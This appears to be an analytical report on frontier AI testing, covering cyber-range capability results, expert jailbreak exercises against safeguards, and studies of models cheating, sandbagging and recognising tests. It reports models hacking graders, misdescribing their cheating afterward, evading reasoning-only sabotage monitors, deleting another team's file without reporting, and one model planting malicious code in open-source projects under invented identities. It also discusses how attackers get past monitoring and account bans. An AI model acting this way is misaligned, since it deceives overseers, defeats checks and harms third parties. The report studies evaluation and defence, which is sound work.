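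Cost per success can also distinguish between models that have reached the maximum score. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy, but the newer model's median cost was 61% lower.

The measure is most revealing for cheap models. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token range run costs about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get far on The Last Ones, but if a model at that price could complete a range in 2% of its runs, each takeover would cost about $60, less than a single Opus run. A tester who ran that model ten times would have an 82% chance of seeing no success.

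There are costs that this calculation misses. Irregular leaves out the work of developing an agent, fitting it to a target and paying the people involved. A failed attempt may also alert the victim. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, each failure gets the attacker caught with probability *d*, and the attacker otherwise tries again. The chance of succeeding before being caught is:

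*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

An attacker who succeeds in 30% of attempts and faces no risk of detection will eventually succeed. If half of all failed attempts lead to detection, the chance of succeeding before being detected falls to 46%. Cyber ranges without active defenders in effect set the risk of detection to zero.

### Kimi K3 and the gap between open and closed models

Low prices matter more when anyone can download the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, block them or withdraw the model. Defenders therefore have only as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models on its cyber tests, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

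In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

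K3 also trailed on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never achieved the most serious outcome the benchmark measures. The best models achieved that outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

CAISI and AISI concluded that K3 was significantly less capable than the leading American models. The comparison is sound for these tests, but they could run only some of them because of how K3 was hosted, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone.

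For someone worried about misuse, the more important result may be that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting The Last Ones, which it completed in one of ten attempts. The leading models were far more reliable, succeeding in up to seven of ten attempts, but CAISI and AISI had to disable the models' safeguards to test them. A model that trails the leaders can still be good enough to take over a small, weakly defended network, and an attacker who can run it privately does not need it to work every time.

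### Real software with no planted flaws

Irregular's FrontierCyber removes one artificial feature of most ranges. It gives a model real, current software and hardware, along with a security goal that the tester can verify. Irregular plants no flaw, so the model may have to discover one that nobody knew about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol:

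| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Neither model solved any of the challenges in the last row, which Irregular expected to be hardest. These zeros may not mark a ceiling on the models' abilities, because Irregular sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, and its predictions evidently don't match what models find difficult. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The zeros also don't measure how close either model came to solving a challenge.

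OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 38% overall on FrontierCyber. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw to exploit, while FrontierCyber often requires it to find one first. Astra did find several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, which Irregular is reporting to those responsible for the products. One flaw was in a browser for which Irregular had turned off an important layer of protection, so the flaw would not have been enough to take over a browser with ordinary settings.

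Irregular worked with OpenAI on the assessment but still concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It added that the model had not successfully attacked any fully hardened target.

That last finding seems to conflict with Zero Energy, which AISI describes as hardened. Whether a target is hardened matters because OpenAI uses the term to define "Critical", its highest risk category for hacking. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

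OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI says its results support the rating. AISI's results mainly support the second route, though the setup error leaves some doubt about the "from start to finish" part. Irregular's results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra give much less support to the first route. A company network built to good standards, with one Windows protection missing, may also be an easier target than a product with every defence in place.

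### Do undefended simulations exaggerate the danger?

Critics of these tests reasonably object that a real company may have people watching its network, and an intruder who sets off an alarm may be locked out. AISI made the same point about Mythos Preview in April. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered an alert. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

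Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months later in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and The Last Ones could not settle that question because AISI had planted the weaknesses itself.

Nearly all of the nine models Booz Allen tested did well against a planted flaw, but all nine scored zero against a real, unseen flaw in a large piece of software, according to The Next Web. One unseen flaw is a very small sample, though, and GPT-6 Astra's discoveries in Irregular's tests show that this limit did not last.

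Zero Energy addresses more of the complaint because it has stronger controls and no planted attack route. AISI has also tested frontier models on a real system, a test copy of its own defended cloud platform. AISI says the exercise uncovered several real problems, including a previously unknown misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

It is still unclear how well the models would do against active defenders. A median run of 15 hours would give a security team plenty of time to notice an attack, and Irregular's results give some reason to think that having defenders would matter. On its short tasks about evading defences, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was much better at nearly everything else. If that pattern holds on whole networks, ranges without defenders leave out a skill that has barely changed while measuring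 the ones that have improved most.

But simulations can also understate the danger. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in, though also less to search. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and says a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests such help can be large. In its study, novices struggled with the harder capture-the-flag puzzles even when they had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. RAND says people with no security expertise can now solve the same puzzles in under an hour with Claude Code.

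Many real networks are also poorly defended, and The Last Ones may be a fairly good model of them. Reports of actual attacks suggest this too. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. They were using existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and finding organisations that had neglected basic security.

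## Expert attacks on safeguards

AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards before testing the models on Zero Energy. Whether a criminal could get the same help from the public versions depends on how well the safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. Testers check this by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give help it should refuse. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests.

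### Why a refusal rate is not enough

The easiest way to test safeguards is to send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, used a different list. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. Astra also allowed fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

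Such figures are useful for comparing models and checking whether safeguards interfere with harmless work. They are a poor guide to how hard a model is to misuse, because an attacker can keep trying after a refusal. If tries are independent and a safeguard fails on average once in 1,000 tries, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once in 1,000 tries (1 − 0.999^1,000) and a 95% chance in 3,000. A script that sends one request every ten seconds would make 1,000 tries in under three hours.

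Repeated attempts to get past a safeguard are not independent. Some requests may never get through, however often the attacker repeats them, but attackers can improve their chances by learning from each refusal and changing their approach. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, with three AI judges voting on every apparent success. Attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way nearly all failed. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted between attempts, so a test that uses a fixed list of prompts leaves out the attacks most likely to work.

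One success may not get an attacker very far. OpenAI points out in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and argues that the attacker's effort would rise exponentially if each exchange needed its own jailbreak. That depends on whether a blocked request forces the attacker to start over. Suppose a job has 100 steps and each request has a 90% chance of getting through. If every block means starting over, the attacker will need about 38,000 attempts on average to finish the job once. If the attacker can retry the blocked step, the job takes about 111 requests on average. An attacker with a reliable universal jailbreak hardly needs to retry, which is why expert testers concentrate on finding one.

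### How an expert exercise works

In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the arrangement. AISI's team included specialists in attacking AI systems and specialists in biosecurity.

OpenAI gave AISI far more access than a real attacker would have. AISI got prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. It could also read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations, and OpenAI turned off the system that bans accounts. This access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, but an outsider might have needed much longer to find the same ones.

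Testers also need to define a successful attack. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI asked private testing organisations to find attacks that produced prohibited answers to several different requests, judged against written criteria. OpenAI then tried the successful attacks on longer hacking benchmarks, since a jailbreak can also make a model worse at the task. AISI similarly counts only universal jailbreaks that extract prohibited information about as accurately as one could get it from a similar model without safeguards.

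After the testers find a fault, the developer fixes it and the testers attack again. In the 2025 exercise, the two teams met roughly once a week, and AISI supplied more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI fixed faults in the product and in how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further (these are the AI models that flag dangerous content). Some of the faults let harmful material in or out without triggering any check, so testing only the model's refusals would have missed them.

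### GPT-5.5: six hours

In spring 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given AISI, including in long agent sessions.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not check whether the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The model was already available in ChatGPT when The Decoder reported AISI's findings in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

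OpenAI had also run separate exercises with outside experts, and the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those exercises had found and confirmed. This shows that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about. To learn how long it would take to find a new jailbreak, AISI would have had to run a new attack on the final version.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-5.6, released in July, in several rounds. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and the jailbroken model seemed to lose none of its skill on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak that AISI reported before the launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

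AISI found these jailbreaks despite OpenAI's own extensive efforts to find them. Four private organisations attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards running, the model initially solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, under the best attack from those searches, and it solved none after repairs. With blocking turned off, it solved 83.0% under the same attack, almost as many as without a jailbreak. The repairs had therefore stopped an attack that would have been very effective if unblocked, but they did not stop AISI from finding others.

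The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, look better. OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria, and that previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer led to qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI has introduced countermeasures and is still testing them.

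So the outside teams' failure to find a jailbreak did not mean that none existed. They may also have had less information to work with. OpenAI let the GPT-5.6 testers read the safety monitor's reasoning, but for Astra it mentions only feedback on which requests were blocked and at what stage. OpenAI's internal testers could often see Astra's own reasoning and the safeguard policies. Given the refusal rates and the retests, Astra's safeguards are probably stronger than GPT-5.6's, but these results don't show by how much.

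### What expert hours measure

OpenAI accepts that every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and says it wants them to take considerable time and effort to find. Testers can measure that effort in hours of expert work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system and more than seven hours in the other, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

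This is good evidence that the best safeguards improved, but it covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found that some other recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI thinks the developer's investment in defences matters most. The six hours for GPT-5.5 were spent on cyber safeguards, so they don't show that progress has stalled since the seven-hour result for biology.

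Luck also affects these figures, because each one records a single discovery. Suppose a team finds jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate. If it finds its first after six hours, the 95% confidence interval for its average time to find one runs from about 1.6 to 237 hours. On the same assumption, a 40-fold gap between two teams' times is just large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, but the true ratio could be very different from 40.

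The measure also depends on who is attacking. A team that has tested a developer's last three models will know its systems well, and may break the fourth faster even if the safeguards have improved. OpenAI prefers to work with the same private testers across launches because of this familiarity, which improves testing but makes results harder to compare over time.

Breaking a safeguard can take very little time once somebody has found a method. AISI's 10-minute result came from finding and applying a weakness that was already public, and whoever discovered it may have spent much longer. Automation can also reduce the human time needed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool mainly needs computing power, so a count of human hours would make safeguards look weaker or stronger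 depending on how much of the work the testers had automated.

Finding nothing is weak evidence too. If the team in the example above had searched for 100 hours without success, its true average time to success could still be as low as 33 hours. A team could also easily stop too soon. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent was using in that session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

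### What counts as a jailbreak?

The hours spent finding a jailbreak don't measure how much harm it could do, and people may disagree about whether something is a jailbreak. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* explains that getting past a model's own refusal is different from defeating the separate classifier that blocks dangerous content.

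The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone to comply. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it.

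The hours experts spend finding a jailbreak mostly measure how easily an attacker could obtain it. A scale like this would be more complete, but developers have a reason to rate jailbreaks of their own models leniently, so outsiders would need enough detail to do their own ratings.

### Would monitoring stop a real attacker?

Developers reply that an attacker has to get past several layers of protection. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse harmful requests and has classifiers that can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. Another AI model reviews suspicious conversations. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that its systems repeatedly flag.

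The layers are much stronger together if they fail independently. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak requests, and its monitoring system caught 80.6% of a different set of difficult cyber cases. If both rates applied to the same attacks, and the failures were independent, only about 8% would get through. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from the classifiers to make shared weaknesses less likely. But an expert will look for one attack that gets past every layer, and AISI evidently found such attacks on GPT-5.6.

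Account bans work differently because they limit how many times an attacker can try. Suppose again that a safeguard fails once in 1,000 tries, and that each blocked try has a 1% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker with one account then has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned, while an attacker with unlimited tries would eventually succeed.

AISI's experience supports the developers on this point. By the end of the 2025 exercise, its team needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many alarms in the process. AISI concluded that monitoring would probably flag a real attacker who tried the same thing, and that a ban would eventually follow. Expert hours recorded with bans turned off can therefore understate the difficulty of a real attack.

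Bans are less effective against an attacker who can get more accounts. In the example above, 20 accounts would raise the chance of success from 9% to 85%. Attackers may also buy access illegally, as the NCSC has observed, or get a finished jailbreak and skip the trial and error that sets off most alarms.

OpenAI had disabled bans, so AISI's view about them was a judgement based on the alarms it had set off. A direct test would give the experts ordinary accounts, leave bans on, and count how many they lost before they got past the safeguards.

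## Whether models cheat at tests or recognise them

Most tests rely on the model making an honest attempt at the task. But a capable model may look for the answer key, recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, or do badly on purpose. Cheating alone made METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable, because the estimate was either 11 hours or over 270 hours depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating. Several testers now measure these behaviours directly.

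### Cheating on AISI's hacking tasks

In July 2026, AISI reported how often five models had tried to cheat on its capture-the-flag tasks, which require a model to break into a target computer to find a flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules, and the model takes it to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit, such as breaking into the computer that runs the test. The definition does not require any intention to deceive, and AISI did not prompt the models to cheat.

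AISI analysed 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance could shift each rate by two to three percentage points either way. That is too little to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, but models next to each other in the table could easily change places.

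The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the test software to see if it would leak the flag. Some tried more than one of these in a single run. A setup error had made one test impossible to solve. In that test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

AISI saw no clear sign that more capable models cheat more or less often, and thinks a model's training matters more. The evidence is limited, covering only five models from two developers.

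AISI used another language model as a monitor to read each run and look for cheating. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against known examples, but it still misses some cases, so the rates are lower bounds. If it caught 80% of the cheating, for example, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 17.6%. AISI also did not have full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor may have had less evidence for those models than for others.

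These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, so they do not mean that AISI's published scores are inflated by 8 to 14%. AISI's staff also read through the runs behind its published capability results, and know of no cheating that remains in them.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often reported what they had done but said it was allowed. AISI thinks some of this may be honest misunderstanding, but asking a model whether it cheated is still an unreliable way to find out.

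### Gray Swan's much wider range

On 1 December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker with results from 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures cheating, and the rates run from almost never to most of the time:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
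| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the other four from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how it will behave.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's tests, which use ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

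The two tables have no models in common and cover different tasks, so they do not show that cheating fell from 14% to under 1% in five months. AISI told its models to hack, so they were already looking for weaknesses when they came across one they were forbidden to use, whereas Gray Swan gave its agents everyday work. Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, as with the deleted file, which is broader than breaking a rule of the test.

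AISI and Gray Swan also average their results differently. AISI's figure is a share of all runs, while Gray Swan's is the mean of the rates for its 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would get 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. A user whose work resembled that scenario would see a rate of 20%.

Task difficulty probably affects cheating rates as well. Suppose a model cheats only when it gets stuck, and then half the time. On tasks where it gets stuck 20% of the time, it will cheat in 10% of runs. On tasks that are all too hard for it, the same model will cheat in 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol may be a real example. AISI caught it trying to cheat in 12.6% of runs, while OpenAI, using only very hard problems, saw it attack forbidden systems in about half.

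Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so outsiders can't check them. It has also worked with OpenAI, the company at the top of its table, on tests of GPT-6 Astra. That relationship is a reason to have a second tester repeat the result, though slight bias towards a client would be unlikely to produce a gap as large as 0.8% to 62.8%.

The usual reason for caring about a deleted file is the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a model that behaves well on small jobs may still misbehave on unusual ones.

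### Does a model do badly on purpose?

Sandbagging is harder to detect than cheating because a deliberate wrong answer looks like a genuine mistake. Testers usually compare the same model's scores with and without a planted reason to do badly, such as a document stating that developers will retrain any model that scores well in arithmetic. If the score drops only when the reason is present, the model is probably underperforming on purpose.

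A test like this can detect only large drops in score. With 100 questions in each condition and a normal score of around 90%, a five-point drop could easily be chance. The test also misses a model that holds back in both conditions.

The planted reason can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Suppose a model scores equally well with and without the planted reason, but mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test only when the planted reason is there. It may have no inclination to sandbag, or it may have done its best because it recognised the test. Its steady score would then be weak evidence about what it would do if it believed that a high score would have real consequences it wanted to avoid.

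Testers can also tell a model to sandbag to see whether it can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without being caught by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. This is evidence of ability, not of whether Astra would sandbag unprompted. However, a clean report from such a monitor is now weaker evidence that a model isn't sandbagging than it was for earlier models.

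### What happens when a model recognises a test

If a model behaves better because it knows it is being checked, a safety test will make it look safer than it is. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to change the model's awareness and observe how its behaviour changes. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published in November 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that removing the awareness made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding it made misbehaviour less common. This is much stronger evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a correlation between the two would be.

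Hobbhahn also described models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. The rate of awareness was 1% to 2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in some later experimental models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call this kind of reasoning "metagaming" in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, and want to study it now, while models still write much of it down.

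Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look good, though. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that OpenAI found all six models it examined looked less safe in tests than they were in real use. The article also describes an experiment that OpenAI published on 3 November in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, in which GPT-6.1 Sol took a safety test with different stated purposes. The model succeeded 92% of the time when the stated purpose was to check whether it respected warnings, but 18% of the time when it was to check whether the model resisted prompt injection.

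A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or document, hoping that an AI agent will obey it. The agent should ignore it. One likely explanation for the 18% is that GPT-6.1 Sol mistook the warning for a prompt injection and ignored it to pass what it thought was a test of resisting such attacks, rather than out of recklessness.

This should still worry testers, because a model that guesses the purpose of a test may guess wrong, and its score then depends partly on the guess. Neither 92% nor 18% is a good estimate of how often GPT-6.1 Sol respects warnings at work, where nobody tells the model what they are checking.

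Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in its three-day assessment of GPT-6 Astra, but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because it had little time and Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. Across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at that level, and in 50.6% at its highest.

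### What written reasoning can and cannot show

Nearly all these awareness figures come from reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. This text is useful evidence when it is incriminating. For example, AISI found runs in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

A model's silence about cheating is only weak evidence that it didn't cheat. In AISI's study, models often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets how much it reasons before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that AISI classed as cheating. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed most of those actions.

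This makes trends hard to interpret. Apollo saw signs of awareness in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The rate at which a model mentions a test is the rate at which it recognises one, multiplied by the chance that it then writes this down. If both models recognised a test in 60% of samples, the fall would mean only that the chance of writing it down had dropped from about 72% to 27%. Apollo also lacked access to Sol's written reasoning when it later compared Sol with Astra. If its access was limited in the earlier test too, Sol's rate may be lower partly because Apollo had less reasoning to read.

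Newer models also have more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, and counted how often they complied. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. On one general knowledge question, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, then gave the right answer.

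Astra does not seem able to hide reasoning that it needs. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could work through a hard mathematics problem while appearing to write about something else. Its written reasoning is therefore still fairly trustworthy for conclusions that take many steps to reach. But suspecting that it is in a test probably takes very few steps, so the written reasoning may not show that suspicion.

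Even when a model writes about a test, the reader has to judge whether that reasoning affected what it did next. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases where a model acts on its reasoning about how it will be graded or watched, in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. It uses another model to look for such cases, but concedes that this is an interpretation of the text and cannot establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour. Hobbhahn's approach of adding or removing the model's awareness of being tested could, at least in principle, establish whether that awareness changes what the model does.

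Monitors catch more sabotage when they have access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI told Astra to carry out hidden sabotage during a coding job, and found it much better than Sol at getting past monitors that had access only to the reasoning. Almost none of the sabotage got past a sensitive monitor with access to everything. However, OpenAI's working monitor sometimes failed to give a case the highest priority, the level that alerts the security team.

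### Replaying real work

Another way around the problem is to build the test mostly from real conversations, so that it looks like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper from OpenAI, describes taking the beginnings of past conversations, with users' identities removed, and having the new model write what comes next.

OpenAI did this for Astra with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using another model to simulate the tools that Astra tried to use. To check the realism, OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the genuine record from a pair. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

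Astra still voiced suspicion in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Astra's rate is far below the 41% to 51% in Apollo's tests, so replaying real work greatly reduces suspicion but does not eliminate it.

OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some of the best evidence that Astra really is better behaved.

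However, OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour in these tasks by judging the model's written reasoning, and it also reports that Astra's reasoning is shorter and contains less incriminating material. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning. The method also covers only situations that have already come up at OpenAI, so it could miss a model's most dangerous behaviour.

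### GPT-6 Astra: 0% or 12%

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model its most aligned yet. As one example, the introduction to its announcement cites a new test in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48.2% of the time and Astra never did. Later that month, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. The two results suggest opposite conclusions about whether Astra stays within its limits better than its predecessor.

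OpenAI built its test after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted a second copy of the flag outside the assigned target. One hiding place was an internal server for software packages, with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator, read confidential test material and steal the flag. The server was a honeypot, a tempting target set up only to see who attacks it. Breaking in took real effort, but much less than solving the assigned problem.

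OpenAI's announcement gives Sol's rate as 48.2%. The system card gives 55.4%, and 59.6% for a slightly updated version of the test, in which Sol got into the honeypot in 53.0% of cases. Astra's corresponding rate was zero each time. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3% of cases, so it nearly always failed at its task while an easier, dishonest option was available.

OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots like these, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If so, the zero result is good evidence that the training carried over to a new situation. But the test covers only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that the result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

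Other tests in the same system card support this. OpenAI put models in office settings where they ran into a barrier, such as an access error, and checked whether they looked for a way around it. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. By OpenAI's own measurements, Astra is much better than Sol at respecting limits but still ignores them fairly often.

AISI used a different scenario to test whether Astra would attempt a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people use. It told Astra to solve a difficult cyber challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI simulated the whole scenario, using other language models in place of the tools and the outside world.

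When AISI's instructions did not specify whether the internet was in bounds, Astra wrote malicious contributions to open-source projects unrelated to its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It invented identities to deceive the projects' developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

That is a 30-fold drop from a change in wording, so much of the behaviour depended on a gap in the instructions. But misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to lead to trouble, Astra considered scope every time and often attacked outside targets anyway. It frequently tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated messages, even when it had recognised them as automated.

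The simplest explanation for the apparent conflict between these results is that they measure different habits. OpenAI tested whether Astra would steal the answers to the test it was taking, and AISI tested whether it would attack strangers' software on the internet. Training that penalises the first may do little to prevent the second. In both cases the model had to infer a limit that nobody had stated, but a server holding confidential test answers may be easier to recognise as forbidden than an open-source project that invites contributions from anyone.

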